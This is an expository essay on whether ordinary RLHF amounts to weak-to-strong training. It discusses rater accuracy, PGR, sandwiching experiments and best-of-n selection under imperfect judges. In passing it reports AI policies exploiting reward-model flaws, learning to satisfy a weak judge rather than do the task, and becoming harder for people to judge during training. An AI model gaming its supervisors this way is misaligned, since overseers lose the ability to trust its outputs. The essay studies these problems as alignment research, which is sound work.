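# Ordinary RLHF as an unacknowledged form of weak-to-strong training

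## How RLHF uses human raters, and what weak-to-strong training is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. A rater, also called a labeler or annotator, is a person paid to compare, score or write model responses for training. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It suits goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write as a formula. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of most leading language models have relied on it since.

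### From pretrained model to assistant

The process starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Such a model contains a great deal of information but does not answer questions reliably. Lambert gives the example of a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. A model of the same size that had gone through further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and RLHF is one part of it.

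Most accounts of RLHF use InstructGPT as their main example. OpenAI built it from GPT-3 and then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors provided the human feedback. They began by writing demonstrations, which were responses they thought a good assistant should give. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such responses, using about 13,000 prompts.

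After that the raters turned from writing to judging. A rater saw between four and nine model responses to the same prompt and ranked them, and the researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons (a ranking of nine responses contains 36). They collected such rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model. This is a second language model, with its output layer changed so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response. The number has to predict which response raters would prefer. The usual link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

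$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A leads by 2, it is 88%, and if A leads by 4, it is 98%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. Because this leaves the scale without a natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0.

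The reward model is trained to give high probability to the choices raters made. The formula does not account for which response was really better, so if raters consistently pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, a reward model that fits them well will score the wrong answer higher. The formula does allow for inconsistent raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it can be read as describing a noisy or unreliable judge, who favors the response with the higher reward but does not always pick it. Some inconsistency is normal. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data about 70% of the time.

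The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the "policy", writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step, because the reward model stood in for the raters. The reward model could be much smaller than the policy. They used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

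A reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, and a policy that chases its score too hard will find the places where the approximation fails. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the policy's probabilities over responses differ from those of the starting model. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it change more to increase reward. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses, training a new reward model on them, and running the reinforcement learning again, so raters in later rounds judge responses from a better model than raters in the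 first round did.

Post-training has grown since 2022. Lambert divides its current form into fine-tuning on example responses, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematics answer with the known one, so no rater has to judge the response. Much of the training for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, still uses RLHF and its close relatives.

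### Weak-to-strong training and weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from labels provided by a less capable supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned about future models that surpass people, which people could supervise only weakly. No such model existed yet, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

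They first fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does with some errors. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tune the same large model on correct labels instead. Its accuracy after this training is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for the best the large model could do on the task if its supervisor made no mistakes.

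It isn't obvious in advance what the large model will learn from faulty labels. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes two possible outcomes. The large model may learn what its supervisor was trying to convey, or it may also copy the supervisor's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

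Weak-to-strong training is a setup that may or may not produce weak-to-strong generalization. A student that learned to reproduce every label its supervisor would give, including the wrong ones, would fully meet its training objective but be no more accurate than the supervisor. A method can also succeed in this setup without generalization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods and explicitly allowed methods that do not use generalization. One of their baselines trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. Any gain from that comes from better labels and does not require the student to be more accurate than the labels it learns from.

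Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student that learned from it 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The gap is 30 points, the student has closed 15 of them, and PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. (In the 2023 experiments nearly all the students beat their supervisors, by margins that varied a good deal with the task.)

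PGR is a fraction, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. A supervisor at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give a PGR of 0.5. Computing it requires correct labels, both to train the comparison model and to score the test. Researchers have these labels in experiments where a small model is the supervisor, but they may have no ceiling to measure against for a task that human raters cannot judge reliably.

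### Easy-to-hard generalization

A supervisor can also fall short by being unable to label the hard cases at all. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model performs well on hard problems after training only on easy ones with reliable labels. Those labels cover only part of the task, whereas the labels in weak-to-strong training cover all of it but are sometimes wrong. A company that told its raters to skip whatever they could not judge would be moving from weak-to-strong training toward the easy-to-hard setting.

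Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, test models on hard questions after training on easy ones, where "training" includes simply placing a few solved examples in the prompt. They compare the score with two others on the same hard questions: that of the model after training on hard examples, and that of the model with no training on the task. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is

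$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on hard test questions. If a model scores 60% untrained, 67% after training on easy data and 70% after training on hard data, its SGR is 7/10, or 70%. That is the bottom of the range that Hase and colleagues usually found. The easy data produced most of the gain that the hard data did, but both gains were small compared with the model's untrained score of 60%.

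PGR measures improvement from the weak supervisor's score, while SGR measures it from the strong model's score before training. Suppose the strong model in the last example learns from a weak supervisor that is right 50% of the time, and again reaches 67% against a ceiling of 70%. Its PGR is 17/20, or 0.85, but it was already 10 of those 17 points ahead of its supervisor before training. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because, in their experiments, it could far outscore a trained weaker model. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a result. On chess puzzles, some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no training. A high PGR shows that a model is well ahead of its supervisor, but one also needs the untrained score to tell whether the supervisor's labels caused that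 lead.

### Elicitation

The usual explanation of how a student could outperform the labels it was trained on is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new. The pretrained model that named George W. Bush and then moved on to the Gregorian calendar already had the fact. It needed training to give the fact and stop. Burns and colleagues make a similar argument about harder tasks. If a model can write complicated code, it probably also represents in some form whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to indicate that the supervisor wants that judgment. Labels with some mistakes might be enough for this, though they would be a poor way to teach programming.

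Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the boundary at what a model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts. Training is elicitation if it makes such responses more likely, and creation if it brings new ones within reach. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly elicits, because at the optimum a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. A response that the starting model gives 1% of the time can therefore become more likely than one it gives 99% of the time, provided its reward is higher by more than about $4.6\beta$. A response with almost no initial probability would need a much larger reward advantage.

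In practice, it is hard to tell whether training elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. Researchers also disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation. Lambert thinks elicitation describes light post-training well, but expects it to fit frontier models less as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning. At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method for eliciting a model's abilities without human labels, and treats this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization with the weak supervisor removed.

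Burns and colleagues wrote about weak human supervision as a future problem, but *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that weak-to-strong generalization without added techniques operates in the same setting as classical RLHF, where the learner treats a person's judgments as correct even if that person is mistaken about what the model did. The question is whether today's production models are already more capable than their raters at some of the work and, if so, how much they depend on weak-to-strong generalization to surpass them. A model can also surpass its raters without such generalization, so answering this requires distinguishing the different ways it can happen.

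## In what sense raters are weaker than the models they train

The claim that RLHF is already a form of weak-to-strong training rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some prompts, raters cannot reliably tell which response is better.
2. Developers train on the raters' judgments of those prompts anyway.
3. The trained model still does well on such prompts, better than it would if it had only learned to reproduce the raters' judgments.
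4. So the model has generalized beyond its supervision.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if other sources of good performance are ruled out. A model may do well on hard programming prompts because developers also used unit tests in training, in which case the raters' judgments contributed nothing. It may have been just as good before RLHF began. Or the raters' mistakes may have been scattered enough to cancel out across many examples.

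It is also hard to show that the model does well on such prompts, because whoever checks the responses has to judge them better than the raters did. The evidence therefore comes from tasks with expert labels, known answers or tests to run, where a developer could have trained on that better signal instead of the raters' judgments. Where the raters' judgments are the best signal available, nobody can check the third premise directly.

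How much the argument explains also depends on how many prompts "some" refers to. If raters fail on one prompt in fifty, the argument can be sound and still explain very little of what makes a model good.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

A rater may be worse than the model at producing answers. Most people could not write a sorting program or a sonnet as quickly as a current model, and many could not write one as well. But RLHF mainly asks raters to choose between responses, and people can often choose well between things they could not make. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk on extending RLHF, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the example of smartphone buyers, who can work out which phone they prefer without being able to build one. If raters choose correctly, the model learns from correct labels. It may end up writing far better than its raters, but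 it has not had to overcome any mistakes in its supervision.

A rater may instead be worse at judging, and pick the wrong one of the same two responses more often than the model would. This is the situation in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

Comparing a rater with a model as judges is complicated because the model's accuracy depends on how one asks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few solved examples in the prompt, gets it to perform well. Such a model may still do badly when asked directly. They tested an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. It got 57.2% right when asked directly and 61.9% when the prompt included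 five solved questions. It reached 65.6% when it also reasoned step by step and a model trained on human preferences picked the best of 20 attempts. People working alone averaged 57.2%, the same as the assistant's direct answers but more than eight points below its best result.

A model's latent judgment is the judgment that good elicitation would bring out of it. Raters can be more accurate than this overall but less accurate on some prompts. Suppose raters choose correctly in 85% of 900 ordinary comparisons and 55% of 100 difficult ones, while the model's latent judgment is right in 80% and 75%. The raters are right 82% of the time overall and the model 79.5%, but the model is 20 points more accurate on the difficult comparisons, so the raters' labels there are weak supervision.

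RLHF counts as weak-to-strong training only if raters are worse than the model at judging answers, either on all prompts or on a subset of them. It is not enough that they are worse at writing answers. The subset version is the easiest to defend because it claims the least, but it leaves open how large the subset is and how much of the model's ability comes from it.

### Whether people can still judge current models

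The argument combines premises from different researchers, and some who accept one premise reject another, at least for present models.

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal on "narrowly superhuman models" is an early source for the premise that raters already fall short. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, Cotra suggested that researchers look for problems on which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. The example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had learned from far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also from outdated and debunked studies and social media posts by people who knew little about medicine. Someone without medical training could not easily tell which of these an answer drew on.

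Burns and colleagues, by contrast, place weak human supervision in the future, as Leike did in the 2023 talk. Leike argued that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with AI progress, so at some point models will take on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably, and RLHF should start failing there. Leike's example was a model that writes an entire code base. People already miss many bugs in code that other people wrote, and a large body of machine-written code could contain subtle bugs that no rater would find.

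In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) noted that the strong students in the weak-to-strong experiments had not outperformed their weak supervisors by much at predicting which response people prefer. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not keep working once models are smarter than their raters, though he cautioned that people differ from small models and the inference is only an analogy. But he also said, "Right now humans are not actually weak supervisors", because people hired to look at responses from ChatGPT or Claude can usually tell whether they are good.

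In the same talk, Leike used the phrase "RLHF YOLO story" (from "you only live once") for the most extreme way of relying on generalization, in which developers collect a lot of human feedback and hope for the best. This is close to the second premise, but Leike was describing a possible strategy for tasks that people cannot supervise. He had doubts about it but thought it was worth testing. According to the argument, companies already do this on part of their data.

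"Usually" allows for prompts on which raters do fail, and some of Leike's own research depended on finding them. He explained that his team at OpenAI chose bug detection for its work on AI critics because they wanted a real task that was hard for people and that models were already good at. So he accepted that raters were weak on at least one kind of work while denying that they were weak in general. These claims are compatible, and the argument that ordinary RLHF is a form of weak-to-strong training depends only on the first.

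More recent statements from Anthropic are similar. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) writes that developers have not yet really met the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. People can still understand what current models do by reading records of it. Another model's help is useful for some long records, but Hubinger attributes this to the amount of material and does not think any of it is beyond human understanding. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment researchers were still working "on easy mode" because "we can still read and understand" models' outputs. Much of what developers do depends on this, from making training data to measuring progress. Leike also lists reading transcripts among the jobs that Claude, Anthropic's model, now mostly does.

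These statements are about researchers with time, tools and expert knowledge of AI who are mainly looking for misbehavior such as deception, whereas the first premise is about hired raters deciding which answer is better. A rater may see that an answer about medication is polite, relevant and not deceptive without knowing that the dose is wrong. Hubinger and Leike could therefore be right about oversight even if raters choose wrongly on many factual or technical prompts. Both also wrote before the models of mid-2026.

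In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, described those later models as "incredibly good at software engineering". But he also argued that the evidence for fairly good behavior in current models comes from training systems that are "subhuman in a lot of ways". He expects that evidence to become unreliable once models pass human level and people no longer understand what they are rewarding. His view that models are stronger than people at some work and weaker at much of the rest fits the subset version of the argument.

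Irving is more doubtful of the conclusion that models generalize well beyond what their supervisors can check. One reason is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions and had taught it fairly well to avoid racist answers. When they added training on poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. Another reason comes from Go. A program that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a better one. An RLHF policy trained against a weak judge could likewise learn what satisfies that judge, in which case RLHF would be weak-to-strong training without the generalization.

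The second premise, that developers train on judgments raters are not competent to make, has less direct support. Hubinger writes that alignment training for production models still relies heavily on human iteration and review. This suggests that human judgment matters a great deal, but not that developers use it where it is unreliable. Irving believes, but does not know for certain, that since OpenAI's o1, companies have also trained models against other models' critiques of their work. If so, some of the hard prompts may have a supervisor other than the rater.

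*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) identifies generalization and scalable oversight as two leading candidates for handling work that no person can evaluate. Scalable oversight covers methods for helping people supervise systems that may outperform them, often by having an AI system point out flaws or argue a case. The paper is about AI agents that do alignment research, where some results may rest on arguments people cannot assess, so it treats reliance on generalization as a deliberate choice with known difficulties. The argument about RLHF is that developers made a smaller version of the same choice without discussing it.

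### Measurements of rater accuracy

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, which puts only loose limits on how often they were right. If every comparison had one correct answer, then exactly one rater was right whenever two disagreed, so the 27% of comparisons on which they disagreed add 13.5 points to the average rater's accuracy. In the other 73%, both could have been right or both wrong. Under this assumption, average accuracy was between 13.5% and 86.5%.

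A narrower estimate requires a stronger assumption. If each rater was right with the same probability $p$ on every comparison, and their mistakes were independent, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

and $p$ is about 84%. If raters shared mistakes, their accuracy could have been well below this with the same agreement rate. In addition, many of the prompts asked for things like stories, where raters can disagree without either being wrong. The figure also includes no model for comparison, so it cannot show whether raters were weaker than GPT-3 in any of the three senses.

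OpenAI's bug-finding work comes closer. Leike described how people planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and recorded what they had changed. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a critic model to point out such flaws. The critic missed fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT did, though it had an advantage because the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. In a separate experiment, people judged whether programs written by a model were correct, without running the code or writing their own tests. The researchers knew the answers from test cases. People who had the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was within the noise.

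A clear gain would have meant that the critic had information about the programs that the people lacked, making the people weak relative to the model's latent judgment. The experiment did not settle this. It gives some support to the view that raters judge code unreliably, because Leike attributed the noise partly to people not being very good at the task. But it probably understates what raters could do in practice, since programmers who can run the code can catch failures that are hard to see by reading.

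An earlier OpenAI study, which Leike described in the 2023 talk, had a clearer result. People looked for flaws in summaries, and those who were given critiques written by a model found more flaws than those who weren't. This held for summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which a person had planted a subtle flaw. The critiques evidently drew attention to problems that people working alone had missed, so on those problems the model's latent judgment was better than theirs. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. The study also doesn't show that the model was the better judge of whole summaries, because a critic can be useful even if only one of its several objections is right.

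How well raters judge also depends on how the model writes. In another OpenAI experiment from the 2024 talk, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a grade-school math problem was right. When the researchers trained the model only to produce correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. The researchers also tried training it both to be correct and to convince a small verifier model, while a second model tried to get wrong solutions past the same verifier. Over successive rounds of this training, people judged the solutions more accurately and faster, but the model fell well short of the accuracy it could have reached with training for correctness alone. The math was easy and the time limit artificial, but the experiment shows that people can become weaker judges of a model during its training even though they know as much as they did at the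 start.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experimental design that tests a supervisor's weakness directly. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts understand what the task requires but lack some of the knowledge or skill that experts use to do it reliably. They try to get the model to do the task well, using any method except help from experts or from materials experts have written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and the experts then check the result.

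In the full design, the experts compare the model the non-experts supervised with one they carefully supervised themselves. This resembles the comparison behind PGR, with the non-experts as the weak supervisor and the expert-trained model as an estimate of the strong ceiling. If developers ran the experiment with ordinary raters and ordinary RLHF, they would learn how much a production method loses when its raters are not experts, and whether the model ends up more accurate than the raters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on one method of scalable oversight, calls sandwiching the dominant way to evaluate such methods.

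Bowman and colleagues ran what they presented as a first, simplified version of Cotra's proposal. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test. The QuALITY questions were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to find the relevant parts without reading the whole story.

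For each task, the researchers hired five people through a data-labeling company. The participants answered 100 questions while chatting with Anthropic's assistant and another 100 without it. They chose among four given answers, which is closer to what a rater does than writing an answer, so the scores mainly reflect how well they judge answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the weighted votes, the researchers combined the answers of four participants and gave more weight to those who were more confident.

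| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

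On the reading test the participants were clearly weaker than the model. A team of people with no time limit scored 93.5% in published results, so the questions were not beyond human understanding, but five minutes wasn't enough time to answer them well. This complicates Hubinger's distinction between output that is too long to review easily and output that people cannot understand. The distinction holds for a researcher who can spend an afternoon on a transcript, but when a rater has a deadline, length alone can make the model the better judge.

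The gap was smaller on the exam questions. The average participant scored about eight points below the model's best score, but a weighted vote of four participants matched it. Voting added only 1.4 points on the reading test, where none of the four had read the story. So whether raters count as weaker can depend on whether developers use one judgment per question or combine several.

Participants with access to the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both tasks. One explanation is that the participants and the model each had knowledge the other lacked. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and when they corrected a mistake in its reasoning, it would continue from the correction. If this accounts for the gain, each was weaker than the other on some questions, which a comparison of averages would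 not show. Another explanation is that participants were good at eliciting the model's abilities. Some asked about each answer option separately, cleared the conversation in between and looked for inconsistencies. In that case, the model's latent judgment was better than its best-of-20 score suggests, and people working alone were further behind it than the table shows.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that a company could avoid weak supervision by telling its raters to skip questions they are unsure of. Access to the model raised the participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, their combined answer had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scoring allowed, and 19% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the participants' confidence would have let these wrong answers through. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false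 claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible and the participants had no good way to check them.

The choice of participants also affected the result. In each group of five, one person working alone scored far above the others and above the model, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading test. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. On the exam questions, the average participant would then have beaten the model's direct answers and come within three points of its best score. So two of the ten people, all from an ordinary labeling company, were not weaker than the model, and a company that selects its raters carefully can look for more like them.

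The numbers should not be applied directly to RLHF for other reasons too. The scores for people come from four participants and 100 questions per condition, which leaves a margin of error of several points. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters cannot do, although this seems to have taught them little (accuracy with the model rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second half). The model dates from 2022, so its scores don't show what current models can do. The researchers did not train any model on the participants' answers, so the experiment bears on whether raters are weaker judges but not on whether a model that learned from them would surpass them.

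Sandwiching also stops working once a model is better than the available experts, because nobody can check the result. Leike raised this objection in both talks and favored another method for such cases, in which researchers take a real response, introduce a flaw and see whether raters notice it. They do not need to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. This measures how often raters miss a problem even on tasks for which no expert could supply a correct answer. It is difficult to plant flaws that resemble a model's natural mistakes. People tend to introduce flaws that are fairly easy to find, and a rater who catches most of those may still miss many of the model's own mistakes.

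## Judging an answer is easier than producing it

Raters can often choose well between responses they could not have written, so a model trained on their choices can learn to write better than they do without any weak-to-strong generalization. How much better depends on how often the model produces a good response and how reliably raters pick it out.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in five. A developer draws eight answers and passes them to a judge who always recognizes a right one. All eight are wrong with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%, so the judge finds a right answer with probability

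$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

This result does not depend on the judge's ability to answer the question. A judge who would have failed every time gets the same 83% as an expert.

Some RLHF works in almost this way. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained an open chat model partly by sampling several responses to each prompt, picking the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuning the chat model on it. The reward model had learned from more than a million human comparisons. After such training, a model's first response should more often be as good as the best of several responses was before.

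Choosing among a model's answers only helps if at least one is right, and an average success rate can hide many questions that the model almost never gets right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a small Llama model solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem had those odds, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and on those even a perfect judge would usually have no right answer to choose.

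Real judges also make mistakes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a judge who accepts or rejects each answer, after which the developer submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is right, $t$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The judge then accepts a share $s = tp + f(1-p)$ of all samples, and the developer submits a right answer with probability

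$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right. The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all, and only this part grows with the number of samples. For a model that is right one time in five, and a judge who is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Judge is right | One of 8 samples | Unlimited samples |
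|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 83% | 100% |
| 90% | 63% | 69% |
| 80% | 48% | 50% |
| 70% | 36% | 37% |

When wrong answers outnumber right ones four to one, a judge who is right 90% of the time still accepts many wrong answers. Out of 100 samples, this judge accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more samples does not change that proportion. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this on 144 pairings of language models, with one model answering questions and the other judging. The share of accepted answers that were right predicted how much resampling helped, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. Extra samples can do harm if submitting a wrong answer is penalized. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*,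 found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The same judge is much less useful on harder questions. If the model is right only one time in fifty, 16% of the answers that a 90% reliable judge accepts are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics training data. Human experts rechecked answers that an imperfect checker had passed, and they found more false positives among those that had taken many attempts to obtain. A judge's mistakes are therefore most harmful on hard prompts, where the model has the most to learn.

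The limits in the table apply to one round of selection. Suppose the developer trains the model until it is right as often as the accepted answers were, then samples again. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), so accuracy goes from 20% to 50% and then to 80%. But this assumes the judge makes fresh mistakes each time. If the same wrong answers fool the judge in every round, accuracy stays at 50% after the first. Iyengar found that language models acting as judges often repeat one another's mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

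### Evidence from InstructGPT and Llama 2

Leike gave a rough figure for this advantage in a footnote to a December 2023 post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In experiments with InstructGPT, OpenAI had observed a gap of "approximately 2-3 OOMs pretraining compute" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) between its raters' ability to write answers and their ability to judge them. This seems to mean that raters could usefully judge a model pretrained with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as one that wrote about as well as they did.

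The footnote gives no data or method, so it is hard to say how reliable the number is. Leike also limited the estimate to generalist raters and to the prompts OpenAI's customers were sending at the time. The gap could be much smaller on prompts that require specialist knowledge than on requests for things like stories, which most people can judge.

In the body of the post, Leike estimated how far existing techniques could extend supervision beyond human-level models. He expected the ease of evaluation to contribute at least one or two orders of magnitude, and considered a case in which the simplest form of weak-to-strong generalization contributed only one. By these guesses, easier evaluation helps a model surpass its supervisors at least as much as generalization does. In the 2024 talk, Leike said that demonstrations take a model up to a certain level, evaluation takes it further, and AI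 assistance and generalization can add to that. Measuring how much generalization contributes to a production model therefore requires subtracting what evaluation already achieved.

Meta's researchers described the same advantage in *Llama 2*. They argued that a model trained on written demonstrations learns from the bad ones as well as the good, and can write no better than the best annotators. Training on comparisons avoids both problems. Annotators differ less in their preferences than in their writing, so the reward model soon learns to give poor responses low scores. During training, the model may also try ways of writing that no annotator would have thought of but that people can still judge, just as people who cannot paint can criticize art.

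Meta's researchers also hypothesized ("We posit") that RLHF is responsible for models' superior writing, shown by "surpassing human annotators in certain tasks", and they cited two other studies in support. But one of their own observations counts against RLHF being the whole explanation. They compared 180 responses written by annotators with samples from a model trained only on demonstrations, and found the model's responses "often competitive". The model had therefore come close to its annotators' level before any RLHF, presumably because its pretraining data included a lot of writing better than theirs.

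The reward model's accuracy suggests that selection mainly removed bad responses. On new comparisons of helpfulness, *Llama 2*'s reward model agreed with the annotator 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one response significantly better. When the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure, agreement fell to 54.7%, barely above chance. The reward model could therefore discard clearly bad responses but was of little use for picking the best of several good ones. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that the worst responses gradually disappeared over successive versions. Removing them could lift a model above its average annotator even if its best responses never improved.

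Raters who chose correctly among varied samples would produce a model that writes better than they do, so such a model is not by itself evidence that RLHF is weak-to-strong training.

### Where checking costs as much as doing

The advantage of judging depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, aesthetic and factual forms of this advantage. A completed Sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve, and a reader can recognize great prose without being able to write any. Recognizing a fact is also easier than recalling it, but requires having seen the fact before. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell whether a statement of the fact was true before they could supply it themselves, but with too little exposure they could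 do neither.

Lu and colleagues found a similar division across 37 models and nine tests. Using a model as a judge helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less on questions about science, social science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes "essentially the same knowledge as solving it". Both studies tested models, but the reasoning also applies to people. For example, a rater who has never heard of a drug interaction will not notice that an answer omits it.

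On harder mathematics, the evidence that checking is easier than solving is less clear than it first appears. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares how often models got the steps of difficult solutions right with how often they accurately judged those same steps. The second rate was consistently higher, which the paper presents as grounds for optimism about checking. But the two rates would be equal for a model that marked every step as correct, so a higher second rate shows only that the models could spot some of their own errors.

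Even when a rater has the necessary knowledge, checking takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory: if a flaw takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average, someone who looks for $V$ minutes finds it with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Combining this with Iyengar's formula shows how checking time limits the gain from selection. Suppose that, for the model that is right one time in five, the judge never rejects a right answer and a flaw takes 20 minutes to find on average. If the judge spends five minutes on each of eight answers, the developer submits a right answer 24% of the time, barely above the 20% from taking the first sample. This rises to 40% with 20 minutes per answer and 74% with an hour. Checking eight answers for an hour each takes a full working day, so a judge who could write a correct answer in half a day would do better to write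 it.

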